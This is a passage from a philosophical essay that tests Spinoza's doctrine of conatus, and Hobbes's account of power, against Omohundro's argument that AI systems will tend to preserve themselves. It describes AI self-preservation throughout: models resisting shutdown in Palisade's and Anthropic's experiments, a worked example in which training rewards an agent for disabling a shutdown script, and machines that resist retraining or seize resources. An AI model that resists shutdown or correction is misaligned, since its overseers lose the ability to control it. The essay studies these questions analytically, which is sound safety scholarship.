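Freestone is right that a machine must exist in order to do anything, but that doesn't make existing one of its goals. People have to breathe to write letters, but they don't write letters in order to breathe. The machine also needs to exist only as long as its task lasts, so a guided missile needs to survive only until it reaches its target. Garber found a gap in Spinoza's proof between continuing to exist and striving to continue, and Freestone's tautology has the same gap. A program may last for decades without striving to, because people keep finding it useful and maintain it.

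A reader of the essay also objected that an AI system might pursue its developers' satisfaction for its own sake and care nothing about the upgrades that satisfied developers provide. The reader compared this to the many people who want sex without children, although evolution favoured the desire for sex because it produced children. Freestone replied that humans would start to disappear if enough people separated sex from reproduction. That may be true of a population in the long run, but we can't infer from it what any particular person or machine will want.

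The British philosopher Nick Land holds that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes," as Pollack quotes him in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. Land rejects Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, on the grounds that nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating instrumental ones. He ranks improving intelligence above the other drives, and expects a machine devoted to it to outcompete any machine that humans have tied to an outside goal.

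Land's evidence counts against his conclusion. Parental love presumably began as a means of passing on genes, but a parent who dies to save an adopted child is not pursuing any of Omohundro's drives. If an instrumental value can become a final one, real purposes include more than the drives they came from. Land could answer that competition will eventually eliminate such purposes, but his case would then depend, as Freestone's does, on what kind of selection AI systems undergo.

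### What developers select for

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) that AI systems undergo the wrong kind of selection to produce a survival drive. He writes that biological evolution selects whole organisms that live long enough to reproduce, so animals' cognitive abilities exist because they served survival and reproduction. Machine learning selects parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, according to how well the model performs its tasks. Researchers choose architectures and training procedures by similar standards, and none of this selection rewards a system for continuing to exist.

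Drexler adds that it is often unclear what would be preserving itself. One application may call on dozens of models for a few moments each, and many copies of a system can share what they have learned without any one copy lasting. He still expects language models to imitate survival-seeking at times, because they learn from texts by people who want to live. But he thinks this imitation is easier to change than a drive around which evolution has organised a whole animal.

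The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes much the same case in *The Selfish Machine?*, written with Friederich. The paper is a response to Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that natural selection among AI systems will give them instincts for self-preservation and dominance. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. They argue that selection becomes less Darwinian the more foresighted agents direct it, and that breeders can favour docility and obedience. Competition between companies need not change this if customers also want obedient products.

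In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry discusses instrumental convergence using the example of a chess engine, which chooses moves that lead to checkmate but doesn't resist when someone switches it off one move before winning. Its "goal" covers only the game, or even just the next move. He recommends giving future systems goals that apply only while they are running and that remain subject to further instructions. He explains the blackmail in Anthropic's experiment as a model continuing a melodramatic story in the way its training data suggested. That explanation is plausible for a scenario with an affair and a looming deadline, but less plausible for Palisade's tests, which used mathematics problems.

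Boudry thinks machines could acquire a survival drive. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) repeats his view that Darwinian selection works as well in machines as in living things. He fears AI systems that copy themselves outside human control, like domestic animals that go feral, and thinks governments should probably ban such systems.

### Survival as a side effect

The selection argument works well against Freestone and Land, who infer what machines will want from what evolution produces. It works less well against Omohundro, who never relied on evolution and whose chess robot needs only a goal and some foresight. Chin likewise argues that self-preserving behaviour can be a side effect of competent goal pursuit. He adds that an agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for long projects. Developers therefore want agents that persist, but this persistence becomes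 a problem when an agent treats a shutdown order as another setback.

For example, a company might train an agent on 100 long tasks and give it one point for each task it finishes. In 20 of them, a script would stop the agent halfway. An agent that disables the script can score 100 instead of 80, so training favours disabling it, although nobody has rewarded survival. The company can reverse this by deducting more than one point for each disabled script, or more than two if it catches only half the cases. Whether selection for task performance produces obedience or resistance thus depends on what the company rewards and how often it catches the agent disabling the script.

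Nate Soares, co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave another reply in an interview on Clearer Thinking. He used human evolution as an analogy to argue that an AI system's good behaviour in training does not show what a more capable version would do. Sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction, but people can act on it while avoiding having children. The analogy is a reason not to infer a system's goals from its training target, but it doesn't show that those goals would include survival.

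Drexler's more direct defence is that instrumental convergence applies only to systems that *act on* final goals. He thinks advanced AI can do without such goals by answering requests and carrying out limited tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares, according to *Computers Don't Want* (2025), hold that we can reason about an AI system as though it had wants even if it has none. This is reasonable when a system reliably steers towards a result and finds ways around obstacles, but much less so when a model answers one question and stops. Drexler's position is therefore strongest for the systems he recommends, but he says little about when people would want agents, according to *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide.

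Drexler concedes in a note that reinforcement learning, imitation of humans, some designs and economic pressure can all lead to self-preserving behaviour. He calls this "contingent agency" because it results from choices that developers could make differently. Omohundro also accepted that designers could counteract the drives. The two still disagree about what happens when nobody takes precautions. Experiments haven't settled this, since Uuk and colleagues found that there is not yet enough evidence to distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that the test scenarios trigger.

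## Where the parallel holds and where it breaks

### What the accounts share

Spinoza and Omohundro both expect self-preservation from things that feel no fear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Benedict De Spinoza* warns against confusing conatus with conscious effort or with the metabolism of living things, because Spinoza attributes it to bodies that have neither. In a letter to G. H. Schuller, he imagines a stone that becomes able to think while flying through the air. The stone would be aware of its endeavour to keep moving but not of the push that started it, and would believe that it moved freely. Its awareness would not change its path. Omohundro's chess robot likewise needs no consciousness or programmed wish to live in order to preserve itself, only a goal and some ability to predict what would frustrate that goal.

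Both accounts also connect persistence with power. In III P12 the mind strives to imagine whatever increases the body's power of acting, and in IV P38 Spinoza calls something useful if it enables the human body to affect other bodies, and be affected by them, in more ways. Omohundro's basic AI drives include acquiring resources. For example, a robot with more computing power can play better chess. Spinoza also holds that a more powerful thing preserves itself more successfully, and Bostrom similarly expects a more intelligent agent to be more likely to recognise what would serve its goals.

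### The tempting argument

These likenesses suggest a short argument:

1. Everything strives to persevere in its being.
2. An AI system is a thing.
3. Therefore an AI system strives to persevere in its being.

The first premise is plausible in one sense of "strives", but concluding that the system will therefore resist being switched off requires a different sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same tension in Spinoza's own system, where III P6 is most plausible as a principle of inertia for ordinary objects and as a form of egoism for people.

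The premise can be read as a principle of inertia. In Part II of the *Ethics*, Spinoza holds that a moving body keeps moving until another body stops it. Similarly, a program on a server keeps running until something interrupts it, and pressing the off switch is an interruption. A program that stops as soon as someone presses the switch therefore conforms to the principle, just as a ball does when it hits a wall and stops. On this reading, we can't infer from the conclusion whether an AI system would resist shutdown.

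The premise can also be read as active self-interest. In the strong form that Lin attributes to Spinoza, a thing does whatever would help it, insofar as it can. A model that could block its shutdown by editing a script would therefore do so. This reading does predict resistance, but Spinoza's demonstration supports the reading only if we also accept that finite things share the power of a self-causing God. The prediction also looks too strong, because several models in Palisade's tests could have interfered with their shutdown and almost never did. A defender could attribute their compliance to external causes, such as training. But then the doctrine would fit compliant and resistant models equally well, so no test could count against it.

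In *Virtue Constitutivism*, a theory of what makes something an agent, Pino (2026) reads conatus more narrowly, as a conscious desire for self-preservation and increased power. This reading fits people well, but a first premise that used it could no longer be about "everything". Anyone making the argument would then need to show that AI systems have such a desire, which the argument was supposed to prove.

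The second premise needs defending too. Lin answered the time-bomb objection by arguing that a bomb is not a genuine individual, so a reader who relies on his defence can't assume that a model running across a data centre is one. The purpose for which developers built the model doesn't support the premise either. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, classifies advanced AI systems as complex artefacts whose ends come from outside them. Spinoza gives such ends no role in a thing's striving. In the preface to Part IV, he writes that when we say the purpose of a house is to be lived in, we mean only that somebody wanted a home and so built one. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's purpose is a desire of its developers. Omohundro's argument, by contrast, applies only to a machine that has a goal.

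### Survival as an end or a means

In IV P25, Spinoza holds that no one preserves his being for the sake of anything else, because a thing's striving follows from its own essence and not from that of any other thing. He adds that if a man preserved himself for the sake of something else, that other thing would be the foundation of virtue, but he has just argued that nothing comes before the striving for self-preservation. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, preserves itself for the sake of chess.

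This difference affects what we should expect a machine to do. A robot whose only goal is to deliver one parcel has a reason to avoid being smashed by a thief on the way. Once the parcel has arrived, Omohundro's argument gives the robot no reason to avoid being scrapped, unless it doubts that the delivery succeeded. If III P6 applies to the robot, it strives to persevere just as much after the delivery as before, because III P8 sets no time limit on striving.

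In the demonstration of IV P26, Spinoza says that the mind's effort to preserve itself, insofar as it reasons, simply *is* understanding. A defender of the parallel might still argue that he makes survival serve something higher, since, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks our greatest good is the knowledge of God, which we can best spend our lives obtaining, rather than life itself. But a robot comparable to Spinoza's reasoning mind would exist only in playing chess, so it would cease to persevere as soon as it was put safely into storage. Omohundro's robot, which survives in order to play chess, would accept a year in storage if that meant more games later.

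### Which systems resist

Since stones and obedient chatbots also have conatus, we can't predict from the doctrine alone which systems will resist shutdown. But Spinoza does recognise degrees. In Part II, he writes that the more things a body can do or undergo at once, the more its mind can perceive. A follower of Spinoza might therefore expect more capable systems to resist more. That would distinguish an advanced language model from a stone, but it wouldn't explain why two equally capable models respond differently to the same shutdown order.

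Applying Omohundro's argument requires asking what the machine is trying to achieve, how a shutdown would affect that aim, and what it would lose by resisting. Researchers can vary each of these and see whether behaviour changes, as Palisade did when it explicitly told o3 to allow the shutdown. They can't vary conatus in this way, because every system has it under every condition.

### A machine whose goal is to be switched off

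Suppose an engineer gives a machine the single goal of being switched off for good. Omohundro's reasoning implies that it will ask for a shutdown or press the switch itself. Bostrom briefly mentions a similar case, a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long. The machine might protect itself for a while, but only as a means to being shut down permanently. If its owners would restore it from a backup, it would have to delete the backups first, and it would resist anyone who tried to pause it before it had finished.

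In III P4, Spinoza claims that nothing can be destroyed except by an external cause, which seems to rule out a machine whose goal is to destroy itself. In the scholium to IV P20, he writes that a man can no more strive not to exist, from the necessity of his own nature, than something can come from nothing. His defenders could answer that an engineer gave the machine its goal, so its destruction still has an external cause.

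This answer creates a problem for using conatus to explain AI behaviour, because an engineer also gave the chess robot its goal. If a programmed goal counts as external, the robot's self-protection is not an expression of its own striving, and the parallel loses its main example. Treating a programmed goal as part of the machine's nature avoids this problem, but then the machine that seeks its own shutdown is a counterexample to III P4.

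The remaining option is to deny that this machine is a genuine individual, as Lin does with the time bomb. But the two machines might have the same processors, program and ability to plan, and differ only in which outcome their designers assigned a high value. It would be strange if that difference made one a genuine individual and the other a mere collection of parts.

### Whether designers can remove the striving

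Omohundro expects AI systems to protect themselves unless their design counteracts this tendency. According to III P7, however, a thing's striving is its essence, so removing the striving would destroy the thing. Spinoza treats a change of essence as destruction. He writes that turning a horse into a man would destroy the horse as completely as turning it into an insect would.

If a company trains a model to accept shutdown, Omohundro can describe the result as the same machine with one tendency counteracted. A follower of Spinoza could say either that the company has destroyed one thing and made another, or that the original striving remains and a stronger external cause overpowers it. Spinoza certainly allows for the second. He holds that external causes infinitely surpass the force with which a man persists in existing (IV P3), and that only a contrary and stronger emotion can restrain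 an emotion (IV P7). He bases the authority of the state on this principle about emotions. The state controls people by threats, because they refrain from doing harm when they fear a greater harm to themselves.

The penalty for resistance in the earlier worked example works in much the same way, outweighing the machine's reason to stay on without removing it. But designers could also give the machine a goal it can achieve without staying on, so that it has no such reason to outweigh. Spinoza's doctrine rules out that option if the machine is to remain the same thing.

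The difference affects how we interpret good behaviour. If a machine strives by its essence to stay on, then every compliant model has a restrained tendency to do so, which could reappear as soon as the restraint weakens. That may be true of some models, but III P7 is no evidence for it. Fourie also argues that people should manage instrumental goals as structural features of AI systems instead of treating them as failures to eliminate. He bases this on Aristotle's account of artefacts, without making self-preservation part of a machine's essence.

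### What an AI system would be preserving

The phrase "persevere in its being" means little until we know what the being is. A language model's being could be any of at least four things, and an ordinary shutdown affects them differently.

| Candidate | What would end it | Does an ordinary shutdown end it? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, or parameters | Deleting every copy | No |
| One running copy | Stopping that process | Yes |
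| A character, such as a settled manner and outlook | Retraining that changes it | No |
| Final goals | Retraining that replaces them | No, though nobody may achieve them |

Spinoza's definition of an individual, which follows II P13, fits the running copy best. Several bodies make up one individual when other bodies hold them together, or when they pass their motions to one another in a fixed relation. The individual survives if similar parts replace the old ones, so a technician could replace the processors one by one without ending it. Even an identical copy on another continent would be a separate individual, because its parts and those of the first copy would not pass their motions to one another in a fixed relation.

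If conatus belongs to the running copy of a model, shutdown threatens the thing conatus preserves. But routinely closing the process also ends that copy, so the copy should resist it as much as the permanent withdrawal of the model. In Palisade's tests, models resisted shutdown more when it would be permanent. If that difference reflects self-preservation at all, it fits the other candidates for what has conatus better than it fits the running copy.

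In the scholium to IV P39, Spinoza says he sees no reason to think that a body dies only when it becomes a corpse. He had heard of a Spanish poet who recovered from an illness but forgot his past so completely that he did not believe he had written his own plays and tragedies. Spinoza adds that one could have taken the poet for a grown-up child if he had also forgotten his native language. On this view, retraining might end an AI system even if its hardware kept running.

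The two accounts come closest here. Bostrom suggests that for software able to change bodies and exchange memories, continuity of goals may be a key part of survival. He proposes distinguishing such agents, for some purposes, by their final values rather than their bodies or personalities. On both accounts, we would therefore worry more about an AI system resisting retraining than about it resisting a brief power cut.

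Spinoza and Bostrom still use different tests of survival. Spinoza's poet lost his memory, and Spinoza does not say whether he still wanted to write plays. If he did, he might have survived by Bostrom's standard, which is whether goals persist. Spinoza declined to pursue what makes someone the same individual, for fear of giving superstitious people material for new questions. Anyone who argues from conatus has to settle this first. Omohundro's argument does not depend on it, because a machine has a reason to protect whatever will carry out its task, whether that is itself, a copy or a successor.

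### Would rational machines agree with people?

Some hopeful proposals for AI safety draw on Spinoza. For example, jeff962 expects that a machine that had absorbed the *Ethics* would have no reason to harm rational beings. The obvious support for this view is IV P35 to IV P37, where Spinoza argues roughly as follows.

1. Whatever agrees with our nature is good for us (IV P31).
2. People who follow reason do only what is good for human nature, so they agree with one another (IV P35).
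3. Their highest good is to know God, or Nature, and all of them can have it equally (IV P36).
4. So each of them desires for others the good that he desires for himself (IV P37).

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why an egoist could accept this conclusion. Understanding is not scarce, so nobody has to compete for it, and people are more useful to one another when they are more rational.

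But step 2 relies on a nature that human beings share. In the first scholium to IV P37, Spinoza applies the same reasoning to animals and reaches a much harsher conclusion. He calls the law against killing them superstition. He grants that they feel, but says we may use them as we please because their nature differs from ours. He adds that a being's right extends as far as its power, so people have far greater rights over animals than animals have over people. By this reasoning, if a machine has a different nature from ours and more power, it may use us as it pleases.

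A hopeful reader can reply that the machine would share our reason, which Spinoza thinks animals do not. Spinoza gives this reply some support in the scholium to IV P36, where he says that the common good follows from the very nature of reason. But in the same sentence he derives that good from the essence of man, insofar as reason defines it. He never had to consider a being that reasons as we do but has nothing else in common with us.

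Even if reason is enough for agreement, the agreement might not extend to practical matters, since two minds that share a theorem still can't both use the same electricity. Spinoza's argument from usefulness also works less well for machines. He writes that two individuals of entirely the same nature are twice as powerful when they unite, and by that standard a machine's best partner would be a copy of itself.

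Spinoza thought that people rarely live by reason, so he wanted a state that could keep the peace by threatening them instead of relying on rational agreement. A developer who took his advice would likewise not rely on a machine's wisdom.

### Hobbes as a closer precedent

Thomas Hobbes is a closer precedent than Spinoza for the connection between security and power. In *Leviathan*, he defines a man's power instrumentally, as his present means to obtain some future good. In chapter 11, he attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". He argues that people sometimes seek more power because they hope for greater pleasure or would not be content with a moderate amount, but also because they cannot otherwise secure what they already have. Even kings, whose power is greatest, keep trying to secure it by laws at home and wars abroad.

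The same reasoning applies easily to a machine. A chess robot with enough electricity for today's games might try to control a second supply because it can't be sure of tomorrow's. This motive doesn't depend on the robot's essence, and a reliable supply would weaken it. Hobbes also comes close to the instrumental convergence thesis, since he holds that people with very different passions all try to secure a contented life and differ only in how. He expects fear of oppression to lead people either to strike first or to seek help from others. Omohundro's robot similarly acts against a person who might unplug it.

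Hobbes writes as though people could always tell which course would give them more power, and modern versions of his argument share this weakness. Tarsney points out that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. For example, money may be worth more than military command to one agent and less to another. Tarsney thinks convergence on power is more informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal.

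Hobbes is much less like Omohundro on survival itself. He thinks that people who compete for the same thing are mainly pursuing their own conservation, so they value survival for its own sake. He also thinks their fear of death makes them willing to obey a common power. A machine without such fear would have no reason to obey a threat of destruction unless being destroyed would put its goal at risk. The threat would fail if the machine expected a copy to finish the job.
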